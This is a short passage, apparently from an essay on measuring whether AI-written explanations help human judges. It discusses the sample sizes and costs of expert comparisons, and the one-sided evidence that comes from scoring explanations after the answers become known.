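The cost limits how small a gain a sample can detect. If two people judge each case, one with the explanation and one without, detecting a gain of 20 points takes about 50 cases, or $250,000 at $5,000 a case. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 800 cases, or $4 million. Even then, the experts will be unable to resolve some cases, and leaving those out brings back the bias towards cases with answers.

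Trainers can also record explanations and readers' decisions, then score them when answers arrive, as when a patient's illness becomes clear or a checked proof settles an old conjecture. This takes little extra work, but by then the model that wrote the explanations may be out of use. The answers can also be one-sided. If reviewers judge a huge program safe, someone may later prove them wrong by finding a backdoor, but the passing of time can't prove them right. Records of such cases can show that explanations misled people, but not how often they helped.
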